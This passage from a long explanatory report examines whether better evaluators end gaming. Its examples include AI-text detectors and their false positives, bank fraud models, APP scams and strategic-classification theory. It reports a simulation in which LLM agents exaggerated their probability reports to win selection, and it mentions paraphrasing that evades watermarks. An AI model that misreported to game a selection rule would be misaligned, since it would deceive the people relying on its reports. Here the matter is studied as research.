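| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | About 5% of longer ones, up to 21% of shorter ones |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | About half or more in most categories |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | High throughout |

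The ranges span different kinds of text, and the ranges for missed passages also span different models. The researchers set each detector's threshold to suit the test passages, which makes all four detectors look slightly better than they are.

Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.9998 on medium and long passages. By Sadasivan and colleagues' formula, TV must then have been at least about 0.98, so the human and AI passages hardly overlapped. The limit on detection is real, but these models were far from it when they wrote in their ordinary style.

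But a manipulator can aim for a different style, and GPTZero's results show how much an off-the-shelf tool can achieve. Pangram resisted that tool at its default setting, though the tool's makers could still adapt it to Pangram. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race that will change their figures, and newer models have already replaced all four that they tested. *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?*, an August 2026 article from the University of Western Australia, describes current detectors as better in some settings but still open to evasion and prone to false positives.

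According to the same article, the European Union now requires labels or watermarks on AI-generated content. Watermarks would help catch students who paste in an answer unchanged. But Sadasivan and colleagues pointed out that watermarks work only if all the major models use them, and in their test paraphrasing removed most of the protection.

### False accusations

Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages as AI-written at most of the fixed thresholds that Jabarian and Imas tried. By the usual statistical rule, zero errors in a sample that size is still compatible with a true error rate as high as about 0.15%. At that rate, a university that checked 100,000 honest essays a year could accuse 150 innocent students. As with spam and network break-ins, the share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common cheating is.

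The risk also builds up for each student. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a student who hands in 40 honest essays during a degree has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that mistakes one of a student's essays for AI writing may well do the same with others in the same style.

None of the test passages were student essays, so the study can't show which students would suffer most. Jabarian and Imas do raise the case of people who write their own draft and then use AI to correct the grammar or, if they are not native speakers, to rephrase it. A detector may correctly flag that text as partly AI-written even though the student has broken no rule. Jabarian and Imas recommend that schools set a strict limit on false positives and accept that more AI writing will go undetected.

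If Turnitin's text matching wrongly flags a student's work, she can open the matching source and show that she was quoting it, or that it is her own thesis. An AI detector gives a score with no source to check, so it is much harder for her to show that she didn't cheat. Human judges are one possible safeguard. The Scientist's *Why is it so hard to tell if a piece of text* reports that people who use AI writing tools heavily can recognise AI text accurately, and that a panel of them can outperform software. But few teachers have that skill, and individual judgements vary.

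### Changing the task

Berezin's letter proposed basing grades on class discussions and face-to-face exams instead. In a supervised exam, the student writes under observation, so the marker no longer has to work out who wrote the text. In an oral defence, a student who bought or generated an essay has to explain it. Some universities have moved part of their assessment to formats like these since ChatGPT appeared, although take-home essays remain common.

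If cheating falls as a result, better detectors will not be the reason. The change also has a drawback, since a two-hour exam can't test whether a student can plan and carry out a long piece of research. History professors faced a milder version of this problem in 2001. Some set essays tied closely to class material, which were hard to buy or copy, while others objected that students should learn to find their own questions.

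### What the five measures show

Cheating on written work has not stopped, but nobody has a good count of attempts, because some students won't admit to cheating in surveys and detectors don't catch every essay. The best evidence of a decline is that colleges using Turnitin saw fewer papers with large amounts of matching text, but this covers only the kind of cheating Turnitin was built to find.

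How often cheating goes undetected depends almost entirely on the method. Copying a web page unchanged has become risky, as KCUR (2014) noted when Turnitin was adding 300,000 student papers a day. Text matching still doesn't catch custom essays. In tests, the best detector rarely misses unedited AI text, while the others miss it more often.

Students seem to have switched methods as copying became riskier, although no study has followed the same students from one method to the next. The reuse of old essays at Leicester comes closest to direct evidence of this switch, and the tortured phrases show that plagiarists adapted specifically to text matching.

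Some of the harm from cheating falls on honest students, whose grades look worse by comparison and whose degrees become weaker evidence of ability to employers. Cheats also miss what they would have learned by doing the work. A detector's statistics measure neither loss, so it is impossible to say whether cheating has been contained.

Commercial AI-text detectors are cheap. Jabarian and Imas put their cost at 2 to 6 cents for each AI passage correctly flagged. But teachers then have to investigate the flags, and wrongly flagged students have to defend themselves.

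## Did machine learning end payment fraud?

Payment fraud is the theft of money by misusing somebody's card or account, or by tricking its owner into paying. The evaluator is the bank's software, which has only a moment to approve a payment, refuse it or ask for more proof. Cardholders usually notice purchases they didn't make and complain, whereas a teacher may never find out whether a detector was right about an essay. Banks therefore get plenty of correct answers, which they have used to train fraud models since 1992.

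### How a model scores a payment

In the early 1990s, criminals were counterfeiting more and more credit cards despite the cards' physical security features. *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* (Horan, 2014) dates the modern age of fraud prevention to 1992, when HNC Software launched a program called Falcon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Technology Aids in War Against Credit Card Fraud*, HNC had helped develop the technology for the US Defense Department, which used it to find enemy targets.

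Falcon is built on a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights. HNC (1993) said that Falcon estimated the probability of fraud for each payment by comparing it with the cardholder's purchase patterns and the latest fraud trends. This comparison helps because a thief who copies a card seldom knows what its owner usually buys. When a shop asks for approval, a system of this kind looks up a summary of the cardholder's past spending and measures how unusual the new payment is, for example in its amount, place and type of shop. The network combines these measurements into a score, using weights learned from past payments that banks had labelled honest or fraudulent.

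Any one bank sees only some of the fraud, so a small group of banks pooled their data to train Falcon, according to Machine Learning Times. The analytics company FICO bought HNC ten years later and still collects data this way. Banking Day's *AI-Driven Defence* reports that more than 10,000 institutions contribute and that Falcon covers over 4 billion cards.

The bank must also choose a threshold above which it refuses a payment. Suppose that *p* is the probability of fraud, *L* is what the bank loses by approving a fraud, and *C* is what it loses by refusing an honest customer. Refusal is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

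*p* > *C*/(*L* + *C*)

If refusing an honest payment costs the bank £5 and missing a £100 fraud costs it the full £100, the bank should refuse a £100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 4.8%. Among payments at that threshold, it refuses 20 honest ones for every fraud it stops. A better model separates honest payments from fraudulent ones more accurately, but as long as their scores overlap, the bank can refuse fewer honest payments only by accepting more fraud.

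The threshold also depends on the amount. With the same *C*, it falls to 0.5% for a £1,000 payment and rises to 20% for a £20 one. This gives thieves a reason to keep their purchases small.

Fraud is also rare. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* counts about 17 million fraudulent payments among the 111 billion made with European cards in 2024, or one in 6,500. As with Axelsson's network alarms, most flags will be wrong unless the false-positive rate is tiny.

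### What the sellers claimed

HNC and its partners mostly made claims about their products. HNC said in 1993 that Falcon had "already achieved success in reducing fraud losses" at major card issuers. *HNC Software and MasterCard to Use Neural Network Technology for Fraud Detection* (1998) announced a joint system that would give banks a "comprehensive fraud prediction model".

A year later HNC launched a version for online shops. In *EFalcon Preys on Credit Fraud* (1999), HNC's chief, Robert North, said that fraudulent transactions might exceed 10% of online merchants' revenue, compared with less than 1% for traditional shops. Seven years after Falcon's launch, its maker was describing a large fraud problem in the new online market, although North was also selling a product to prevent it.

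Later claims included figures. FICO (2017) advertised a 30% improvement in detecting fraud committed with only the card's details, usually online. According to Banking Day's article, Falcon cut fraud losses by 50 to 70%.

These forecasts are only implied, and at most they imply that fraud would be contained. None includes a date by which it would stop. They are also hard to check. British losses to fraud without the physical card rose from £408 million in 2017 to £506 million in 2018, the year after FICO's announcement, but they might have risen further without the new models.

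### Card fraud as a share of spending

People spend far more by card than they used to, so total losses can grow even while each payment becomes safer. The table shows losses for every 100 dollars, pounds or euros spent. The American figures come from FICO's *Infographic* and the British ones from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. Definitions differ, so comparisons between places are unreliable.

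| Place | Year | Card fraud per 100 spent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1992 | 18 cents |
| United States | 2012 | 5.2 cents |
| United Kingdom | 2016 | 8.4p |
| United Kingdom | 2020 | 7.6p |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | 6.0p |
| United Kingdom | 2025 | 5.7p |
| European Economic Area | 2024 | 3.3 cents |

FICO reports that the American fraud rate fell by 71% in Falcon's first twenty years. FICO sells Falcon, so it has a reason to choose a flattering comparison, and other defences also improved in those years. Machine Learning Times gives a much higher starting rate, with almost 1% of all credit card transactions fraudulent in 1992. Both starting rates could be right only if the average fraud was less than a fifth the size of the average purchase. In Europe today, the average fraud is about twice the size of the average purchase, so the 1% figure is probably too high.

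British card fraud losses barely changed, from £618 million in 2016 to £595 million in 2025. But UK Finance's ratios imply that card spending grew by about 40%, so the loss rate fell by almost a third. More than half of that fall came between 2020 and 2022, and the rate has barely moved since. Starting in 2016 slightly exaggerates the improvement, because that year's rate was 12% higher than the year before. The table leaves out 2017 to 2019 because the published ratios for those years don't fit the published losses. Together, the ratios and losses would mean that card spending rose by about 40% in 2018 and fell by almost a quarter the next year.

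### What the chip did

A card's magnetic stripe carries the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip uses a stored secret key to compute a new code for each payment, so a copied code is useless for the next one. British shops switched to chip cards in the mid-2000s. Thieves could still put stolen stripe data on a fake card and use it where shops had no chip readers, which included most of the United States for another decade. American card networks waited until October 2015 to make shops without chip readers generally liable for counterfeit fraud.

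UK Finance says that counterfeit fraud on British cards has been falling since 2008, and attributes the fall to chips in Britain and their later spread around the world. Fraud committed without the physical card is a useful comparison, because a chip doesn't protect a card number typed into a website.

| Fraud on British cards | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, losses | £36.9m | £4.7m | −87% |
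| Counterfeit cards, cases | 108,597 | 18,477 | −83% |
| Remote purchases, losses | £432.3m | £423.5m | −2% |
| Remote purchases, cases | 1,437,832 | 3,196,962 | +122% |

Banks use scoring models on both in-person and remote payments. If smarter scoring had caused the collapse in counterfeiting, remote fraud should have fallen steeply too. The chip is a much better explanation, and it works by making cards harder to fake, not by improving the evaluator's judgment.

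The chip's effect is harder to separate from that of the change in liability. Making a shop pay for counterfeit fraud can't stop a copied card from working, but it gives the shop a reason to install a chip reader. It can also move losses out of the banks' figures, as Anderson and colleagues suspected had happened in Britain after 2008.

The comparison is imperfect because some counterfeiters probably moved to remote fraud, but they can account for only a little of the growth in remote fraud since 2016. Counterfeit cases fell by about 90,000 a year, while remote cases rose by nearly 1.8 million. The growth of online shopping probably mattered much more. As a share of all card spending, losses to remote fraud fell by about 30%, so better scoring and the extra checks that banks added to online payments may have helped.

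### Strong customer authentication

In Europe, those extra checks are called strong customer authentication. A customer must supply two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). For a remote payment, the resulting code is valid only for one amount and one payee. European law requires these checks for many electronic payments but exempts others, including many contactless ones. In 2024 banks applied them to about 40% of electronic card payments.

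The EBA and ECB found that card payments with these checks had lower fraud rates than those without. They also found that card fraud rates were about seventeen times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the checks may not apply, than when the payment stayed within one country. Both findings suggest that the checks work, but neither proves how well. Thieves may take stolen card numbers to places with weaker checks, so part of the seventeenfold gap may be fraud that the checks moved rather than prevented.

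For bank transfers, by contrast, there is more fraud among payments that had the checks. The EBA and ECB think this is probably because banks apply the checks to larger or riskier transfers. A simple comparison of payments with and without the checks can therefore be misleading.

Criminals have also learned to obtain the evidence that banks check. UK Finance reports that they trick customers into revealing the one-time passcodes banks send to their phones, then use a passcode to make a purchase or add the victim's card to a digital wallet. UK Finance believes the checks have still reduced how much thieves take each time. The average loss in a remote purchase case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. Thieves may also be making smaller purchases because a small purchase has to look much more suspicious than a large one before it is worth refusing.

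In its press release on the joint report, EBA (2025) concluded that the checks remain effective against the fraud types they were "designed to mitigate", but warned of a rise in fraud that manipulates the payer. Such manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in the area in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total transfer fraud grew by 24% over the same period, to €2.5 billion, so payments by manipulated customers must have grown by about 40%, while all other transfer fraud fell slightly.

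### When the victim makes the payment

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal persuades the account holder to send the money. The victim may believe they are buying a car, investing in gold or helping someone they met on a dating site. Fraud models traditionally look for signs that a stranger is using the account, but here the customer logs in on their own phone, in their usual place, and enters their own passcode. These signals are accurate, so a model that uses them to check who is paying will correctly identify the customer and still let the theft go ahead.

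Some scams also create a pattern of payments that the model comes to treat as normal. UK Finance notes that investment scams often begin with small sums that don't look unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. Romance scams average 9.7 payments per case. Warnings may not help either, because a customer who trusts the payee is likely to dismiss them.

Banks have had more success when the criminal pretends to be somebody else. In these scams, the victim means to pay a real payee, such as a solicitor or tax office, but the money goes to an impostor's account. Banks can check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account. Losses to this group of scams fell from about £220 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025. A name check doesn't help when the money reaches the intended payee and that payee is dishonest, because the name is correct.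 Losses to those scams rose from about £200 million to £437 million over the same period.

APP scams cost British victims £576 million in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance's figures for the first half of 2026, when losses to APP scams rose 22% from a year earlier, to £316 million, and losses to payments the customer had not authorised fell 2%, to £343.5 million. APP scams made up 35% of all recorded losses in 2020 and 48% in the first half of 2026.

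A model could use other signals. BioCatch, a security company that co-wrote a foreword to UK Finance's report, says subtle changes in how somebody uses their account can reveal a scam even when the login is genuine. Banks can also examine the account that receives the money, though until recently many receiving banks had little financial reason to do so.

### Making banks pay

In October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) began requiring payment firms to refund most victims of domestic APP scams, up to £85,000 each. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Some banks had already refunded many victims under a voluntary code, but the rule gave every receiving firm a new reason to find criminals among its own customers.

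Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the PSR, found that seasonally adjusted monthly losses to scams over Britain's main instant-payment system were 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. That amounts to £73 million a year. Firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size improved most. The five worst cut their rates by 52–94%, and the five best by at most 23%. Some of this difference could be chance, since an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one.

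One firm that had not followed the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in new machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. The better models probably reduced scams, but the firm didn't build them until it had to pay for the scams it failed to stop.

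The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and could not isolate the rule's effect. Its 21% estimate also counts only scams that victims reported within six months. Investment scams, which cause the largest losses, often take longer to discover.

UK Finance recorded a rise in scams in 2025, while Frontier Economics found a fall, mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim and Frontier Economics uses the date of the payment. Many investment scams in UK Finance's 2025 total therefore probably began before the rule. The delay between payment and closure is a less convincing explanation for the rise in early 2026. Losses to advance-fee scams, in which victims pay a deposit or charge for something that never arrives, rose by 73%, and victims tend to discover these scams sooner. Some of the improvement in the rule's first year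 may not have lasted.

Some criminals also seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses to scams involving international transfers were fairly stable until 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, the net reduction in losses would be only £34 million a year, less than the £44–56 million a year that the rule costs payment firms. But Frontier Economics could not say how much of the increase the rule caused, and thinks that domestic scams would have grown without it. Scams that sent money to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule.

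Refunds gave customers a new way to cheat, by pretending to be fraud victims. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, although a few suspect more false claims than they can prove.

### Safer payments, more victims

Thieves still attempt card fraud. Attempts against British banks, including both prevented and successful fraud, rose from about £1.6 billion in 2016 to £1.9 billion in 2025. Card spending grew faster, so attempted fraud fell from about 22p to 18p per £100 spent. This is modest evidence of deterrence, provided banks counted prevented fraud the same way throughout.

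Thieves' success rate also fell, from 39% of the value they tried to steal in 2016 to 31% in 2025. But the number of cards they stole from doubled, to 3.8 million, because they took less from each. In the first half of 2026, the number of unauthorised cases of all kinds fell by 17%, so the increase may have ended.

British cardholders suffer little lasting financial harm from card fraud, because banks refund almost all of them. Victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams recover less, with banks returning 65% of recorded losses in the first half of 2026. According to PSR (2026), victims got back 88% of the money lost in the cases that the PSR's rule covers. Across the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, compared with 38% for cards. True losses are larger than recorded losses, since a survey cited by Frontier Economics found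 that only half of APP scam victims seek a refund. It is fair to describe card fraud in Britain as contained, but not scams.

BioCatch's data from nine British institutions show *displacement*, with scam attempts rising 62% in 2025 while older methods such as malicious software declined. BioCatch sells defences against scams, but UK Finance's loss figures are consistent with this shift. Nobody has tracked individual criminals from one method to the next, and some of the growth may come from newcomers.

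PYMNTS's *Fraud Becomes a Bigger Cost of Running a Neobank* (2026) reports that digital-only banks are spending far more on prevention while their fraud losses continue to grow. Fraud checks also block honest customers' purchases and delay their transfers. UK Finance's total for prevented fraud, £1.68 billion in 2025, doesn't show how many genuine payments banks blocked to achieve it.

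## Why does manipulation survive a better judge?

Evaluators improved in all five fields, and people kept trying to game them. Economists and computer scientists have built simple models that help explain why. In these models, people decide whether to game a judge by comparing what a pass is worth with what it takes to fake one, and a judge can become much more accurate without changing either.

### The gaming window

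*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with two moves. The judge publishes a rule for who passes. Each person then sees the rule and may spend money or effort to change their signal before the judge applies it. People who already pass leave their signals alone. The others look for the change that would let them pass with the least money or effort, and make it only if passing is worth more to them than what they would spend.

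Suppose the judge passes anyone who scores at least 60, and that when nobody cheats, these are exactly the people who deserve to pass. Passing is worth *b* = 10, and raising the score by one point costs *c* = 2. Somebody with 57 points can pass by spending 6, for a net gain of 4. Somebody with 54 would have to spend 12, so they don't. Everyone within *b*/*c* = 5 points below the threshold games the test.

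If the judge switches to signals that cost 20 a point to fake, this window shrinks to half a point. But if a pass then becomes worth 100, the window is 5 points again. Likewise, a fraudster hoping for one large bank transfer has reason to put far more work into an email than someone selling pills.

The judge can also raise the threshold to 65. With the original costs, only people who honestly score more than 60 find it worthwhile to reach 65, so the verdicts are accurate again. But the gaming continues, because people who honestly score between 60 and 65 deserve to pass and now have to inflate their scores to do so. For a broad class of costs, Hardt and colleagues found that the judge's best rule is a threshold of this kind, and they gave an efficient way to compute it. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best possible accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient method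 exists unless P = NP. Even a judge who knows every cost might therefore be unable to work out the best rule in a reasonable time.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proved that, in this kind of model, any judge who becomes more accurate by guarding against gaming also increases the average burden on qualified people of passing.

The burden is also uneven if some people can game more easily than others. Suppose one group spends 1 unit per point and another spends 2, so their windows are 10 and 5 points. A threshold of 65 lets in unqualified members of the first group whose honest scores are between 55 and 60. A threshold of 70 keeps them out but rejects qualified members of the second group whose honest scores are between 60 and 65. Any threshold in between produces some errors of both kinds. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*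 (2018) shows that such errors always favour the group that can game more easily.

### Three meanings of "more capable"

A judge can become more capable by making fewer mistakes on honest cases, by using signals that are harder to fake, or by updating faster. These improvements affect manipulation very differently.

Making *fewer mistakes on honest cases* changes neither *b* nor *c*. A new model may be better at telling a good applicant from a bad one when neither cheats, but an applicant who needs three more points can still get them at a cost of 6 and gain 10. Greater accuracy can even make gaming easier if it comes from an easily faked signal. Hardt and colleagues note that the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used that number to decide admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books. If the judge in the example above adds a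 signal that costs only 0.5 a point to fake and counts equally towards the total, the judge makes fewer mistakes on honest cases, but the gaming window grows from 5 points to 20.

*Signals that are harder to fake* raise *c*, which does shrink the window. Hardt and colleagues tested this idea on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam. They assumed that removing a link would hurt a spammer a lot, since the link is often the point of the message, but that writing more words would take very little effort. They simulated spammers who responded to the filter. A rule based on these assumptions beat a standard classifier even when the spammers did only a little gaming, and it still did better when the assumptions were partly wrong.

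However, a signal that is harder to fake may also become more valuable. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) studies markets where a score sets a price, such as a wage or an interest rate. If most of the variation in scores comes from gaming, a partial clean-up can increase gaming, because the weight the market puts on the score grows faster than the opportunity to game it shrinks. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, people inflate their signals by *w*/*c*, where *w* is the weight lenders give the score and *c* is the cost of faking it. If the cost doubles but the weight triples, people inflate their signals by 50% more.

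Gans and Kominers found that when people compete for a fixed number of places, as in university admissions, average gaming always falls as the score becomes harder to game.

Faster updating shortens the time a trick works. If a trick costs $1,000 to develop and earns $100 a day, it has to last more than ten days to make a profit, so a judge who blocks it after five days makes it unprofitable. But this works only if each new trick is expensive to develop, and spammers can often reuse an old one.

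### Spammers and filters take turns

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam as a game in which the filter and the spammer respond to each other. The filter starts as an ordinary naive Bayes classifier trained on mail the spammer hasn't altered. For each message the filter would block, the spammer then finds the cheapest set of changes that would get the message through, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth.

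To counter this, the filter's next version estimates how likely a spammer is to have produced each message's exact text by altering a spam message, and adds that estimate to the evidence that the message is spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam message. The table gives the results when the filter treated blocking a legitimate message as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

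| Filter | Spam messages | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Untouched | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | With added words | 481 | 2 |
| Expects added words | With added words | 93 | 0 |

The spammer's response made the ordinary filter useless, but one well-informed update restored its performance. The updated filter even blocked fewer legitimate messages. A spammer who could disguise a message would seldom send it unaltered, so a message that looked like undisguised spam was more likely to be innocent. Spam was harder to catch when the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding words. The ordinary filter then missed 408 spam messages, and the updated one still missed 164.

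Dalvi and colleagues then let the two sides continue for many rounds. In the version with added words, they never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added innocent words until they became common in spam and the filter learned to treat them as suspicious. The spammer then dropped them, so they looked innocent again and could be reused. The filters that expected manipulation did much better than ordinary ones in every round, but the manipulation never ended. The credit formula that Björkegren and colleagues refitted to only the latest data alternated in a similar way.

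The main experiment assumes that each side knows the other's costs and methods. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows a filter perfectly. They also showed that attackers can efficiently learn enough about some simple filters to get past them.

Updating doesn't have to lead to endless cycles. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) presents a way of updating that gradually approaches the judge's best rule for the two-move game if the same kinds of people keep coming. But in the example with the window, that rule is the threshold of 65, and people still inflate their scores to reach it.

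### Some people are better at gaming

Hennessy and Goodhart's judge can subtract the inflation because it is the same for everyone. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies what happens when people differ both in the signal they would send if nothing depended on it, which the judge wants to know, and in their gaming ability, which includes how easily they can inflate the signal.

In the simplest version, a person's signal is *n* + *wg*, where *n* is the natural signal, *g* is gaming ability and *w* is the weight the judge gives the signal. Suppose one applicant has a natural signal of 60 and a gaming ability of 5, and another has 50 and 20. At a weight of 0.5, they send signals of 62.5 and 60, so the better applicant is ahead. At a weight of 1, they send 65 and 70, so the worse applicant is ahead. The judge can't subtract the right amount from each signal because it doesn't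 know how good each applicant is at gaming.

Frankel and Kartik showed that as the stakes rise, signals generally reveal more about gaming ability and less about the quality the judge is looking for. They also found that showing a signal to more people can make it less informative for those already using it. For instance, if employers and landlords begin to check credit scores, borrowers have more reason to inflate them, and lenders may learn less from them.

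*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out how much weight a judge should give such a signal. Suppose that natural signals and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally. If the judge corrects for average inflation, its average squared error is

(1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences between people. The second is the error from gaming. This second error grows very quickly with *w*, because a higher weight makes people game more and makes the judge rely more on the result.

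| How the judge chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses the best weight for honest data | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps refitting until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Chooses the best weight in advance and keeps to it | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The weight that is perfect for honest data does no better here than ignoring the signal. Refitting the weight removes most of the error, but the judge does slightly better with an even lower weight.

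It is difficult to keep to this lower weight. At 0.59, people game less, so their signals become more informative, and a judge who re-estimates the weight from the new data will get 0.74. Adopting that higher weight will encourage more gaming. Frankel and Kartik think that a dominant search engine might be able to keep to the lower weight, but a bank that deliberately ignored useful information would lose out to its competitors.

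Ball (2019) suggests that a separate organisation could get round the problem by combining several signals into a single score. It can give less weight to some signals to discourage gaming, and more to others to keep the score right on average. A lender who sees only the score can't then give the manipulable signals more weight.

Even when people differ in gaming ability, a judge can work out everyone's true quality if better people can always send a higher signal more cheaply. But people still spend money on sending signals. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) calculates how much of the benefit this spending uses up. In the basic case, the share is *r*/(*r* + *s*), where *r* measures how strongly the reward responds to perceived quality, and *s* measures how strongly better people's cost advantage grows with quality. If *r* and *s* are equal, people waste half of the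 benefit even though the judge makes no mistakes. In a contest, the waste grows with more competitors or fewer prizes.

### When honest effort is the best strategy

These models mostly treat every response to a judge as gaming, but a student who wants a better mark can also study. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when a judge can make honest effort the best choice.

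In one example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework. Cheating or copying raises either mark faster than studying does, so it seems that the student will cheat.

But an hour of study raises both marks. To gain the same points dishonestly, the student would need to spend 40 minutes cheating on the test and another 40 cheating on the homework, or 80 minutes in total. If each activity adds points at a constant rate, studying is the best strategy as long as neither mark counts for more than two thirds of the grade. If the test counted for 80%, the student would do best by cheating on it.

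If some kind of cheating, or a mix of several, raises every mark by at least as much as an hour of study and takes less than an hour, a student who wants the highest grade will not study at all under any grading rule that rewards higher marks. If no such option exists, the teacher can always make studying a best response by grading on a weighted sum of the marks with suitable weights.

The condition gives some support to the original prediction. A judge who combines several signals can make honesty the easiest way to do well, even if each signal is easy to fake separately. But this works only if faking them together takes a lot of effort. If a single program could raise both marks by 3 points an hour, it would match an hour of study in 40 minutes, and no choice of weights would make studying the faster option.

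Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the teacher knows how much each activity adds to each mark, and that students always want a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers students who may not fully understand the rule. It also considers pass-or-fail decisions, where students need only enough effort to be reasonably sure of passing.

### When theory does predict an end

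Gaming stops completely only if nobody can profit from faking a better verdict. Raising the cost of each point can't achieve this alone, because someone a hundredth of a point below the threshold would still profit from crossing it. Any fake, however small, has to carry a minimum cost. If it cost 10 to start faking in the first example, nobody would do it for a prize of 10. If the prize rose to 11, people within half a point of the threshold would start faking again. The minimum also has to apply to the most skilled manipulators, not only to the average person.

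Gaming can also end under Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition. Cheating can still bring some benefit, as long as honest effort brings more and the judge has chosen suitable weights.

A judge can also take away the reward for lying. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates AI agents that report a probability and are selected if their reports are high enough. For agents just below the cutoff that could cross it by exaggerating, exaggeration was the best strategy in 100% of cases when only selection mattered. A penalty for inaccurate reports reduced this to 28%. It couldn't eliminate exaggeration because the penalty grows with the square of the error, so a small lie brings little penalty but can still earn the full reward for crossing the cutoff. Exaggeration fell to zero when the system added a payment that cancelled the benefit of being selected through a false report.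 This works only if the system calculates the benefit correctly and controls it, so it can't cancel a bribe from somebody else.

Some rules give people no reason to exaggerate. Suppose five judges want to score an essay 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Both the average and the median (the middle score) are 6. If the judge who prefers 7 reports 10, the average rises to 6.6 but the median stays at 6. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) confirms that no individual can manipulate the median in this way.

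However, the same paper proves that when a panel judges several connected questions, there is often no rule that treats judges equally and questions even-handedly, always gives consistent answers, and also prevents manipulation. The guarantee also covers only one person casting one vote. Three of the five judges could move the median by working together, and so could one person who voted three times.

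## What has stopped a kind of manipulation, where something did?

Spam, search ranking, credit scores, student essays and payment cards are all well known for being gamed, which makes them a biased sample. Researchers and journalists have little reason to write about a trick once it dies out. If better judges had ended gaming in a dozen other fields, the five histories so far would look the same.

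One way to answer this objection is to find places where cheating fell sharply or hardly occurs, and learn why. The reason is usually hard to establish, because several things often change at once. A tax office that buys better software in the year it raises fines can't tell which made people more honest. Experiments avoid this problem by changing the rules for a randomly chosen group and comparing it with everyone else. Three large ones measured cheating on Danish tax returns, in Indian pollution audits and on Indonesian road projects. They may be a biased sample, since a government that lets researchers test its inspectors is probably keener on reform than most.

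### Income that somebody else reports

Taxpayers can game the tax office by underreporting their income. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied this with a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Officials thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half unaudited. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

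The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the tax office, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so evasion was modest overall. Honesty alone can't explain that, because plenty of Danes cheated on income that only they reported.

A simple calculation shows why the second report matters so much. Suppose that hiding some income saves 1,000 kroner in tax, and that anyone who is caught must pay the tax plus a fine of 1,000 kroner. If *p* is the chance of being caught, the expected gain from cheating is

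1,000 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 1,000 − 2,000*p*

With a 5% chance of being caught, a cheater gains 900 kroner on average. If the employer has already reported the wage, the chance is close to 100% and the cheater loses almost 1,000. The fine is the same in both cases, and the tax office needs no special skill to compare two numbers.

The randomised part of the experiment fits this explanation. Earlier audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, presumably because people were already declaring nearly all of it.

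Kleven and colleagues could randomise audits and letters, but not who earned which kind of income. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, so the gap between the two kinds of income is weaker causal evidence than the response to the letters. Audits can miss cash that leaves no record, in which case the true gap is wider. Third-party reports work only if the third party is honest, and a builder and a customer who agree on cash can both keep quiet about it.

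### Auditors whom the plants could not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who measures their emissions on three visits. Until the reforms described here, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories in the control group of a later experiment paid an average of 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors apparently made up readings.

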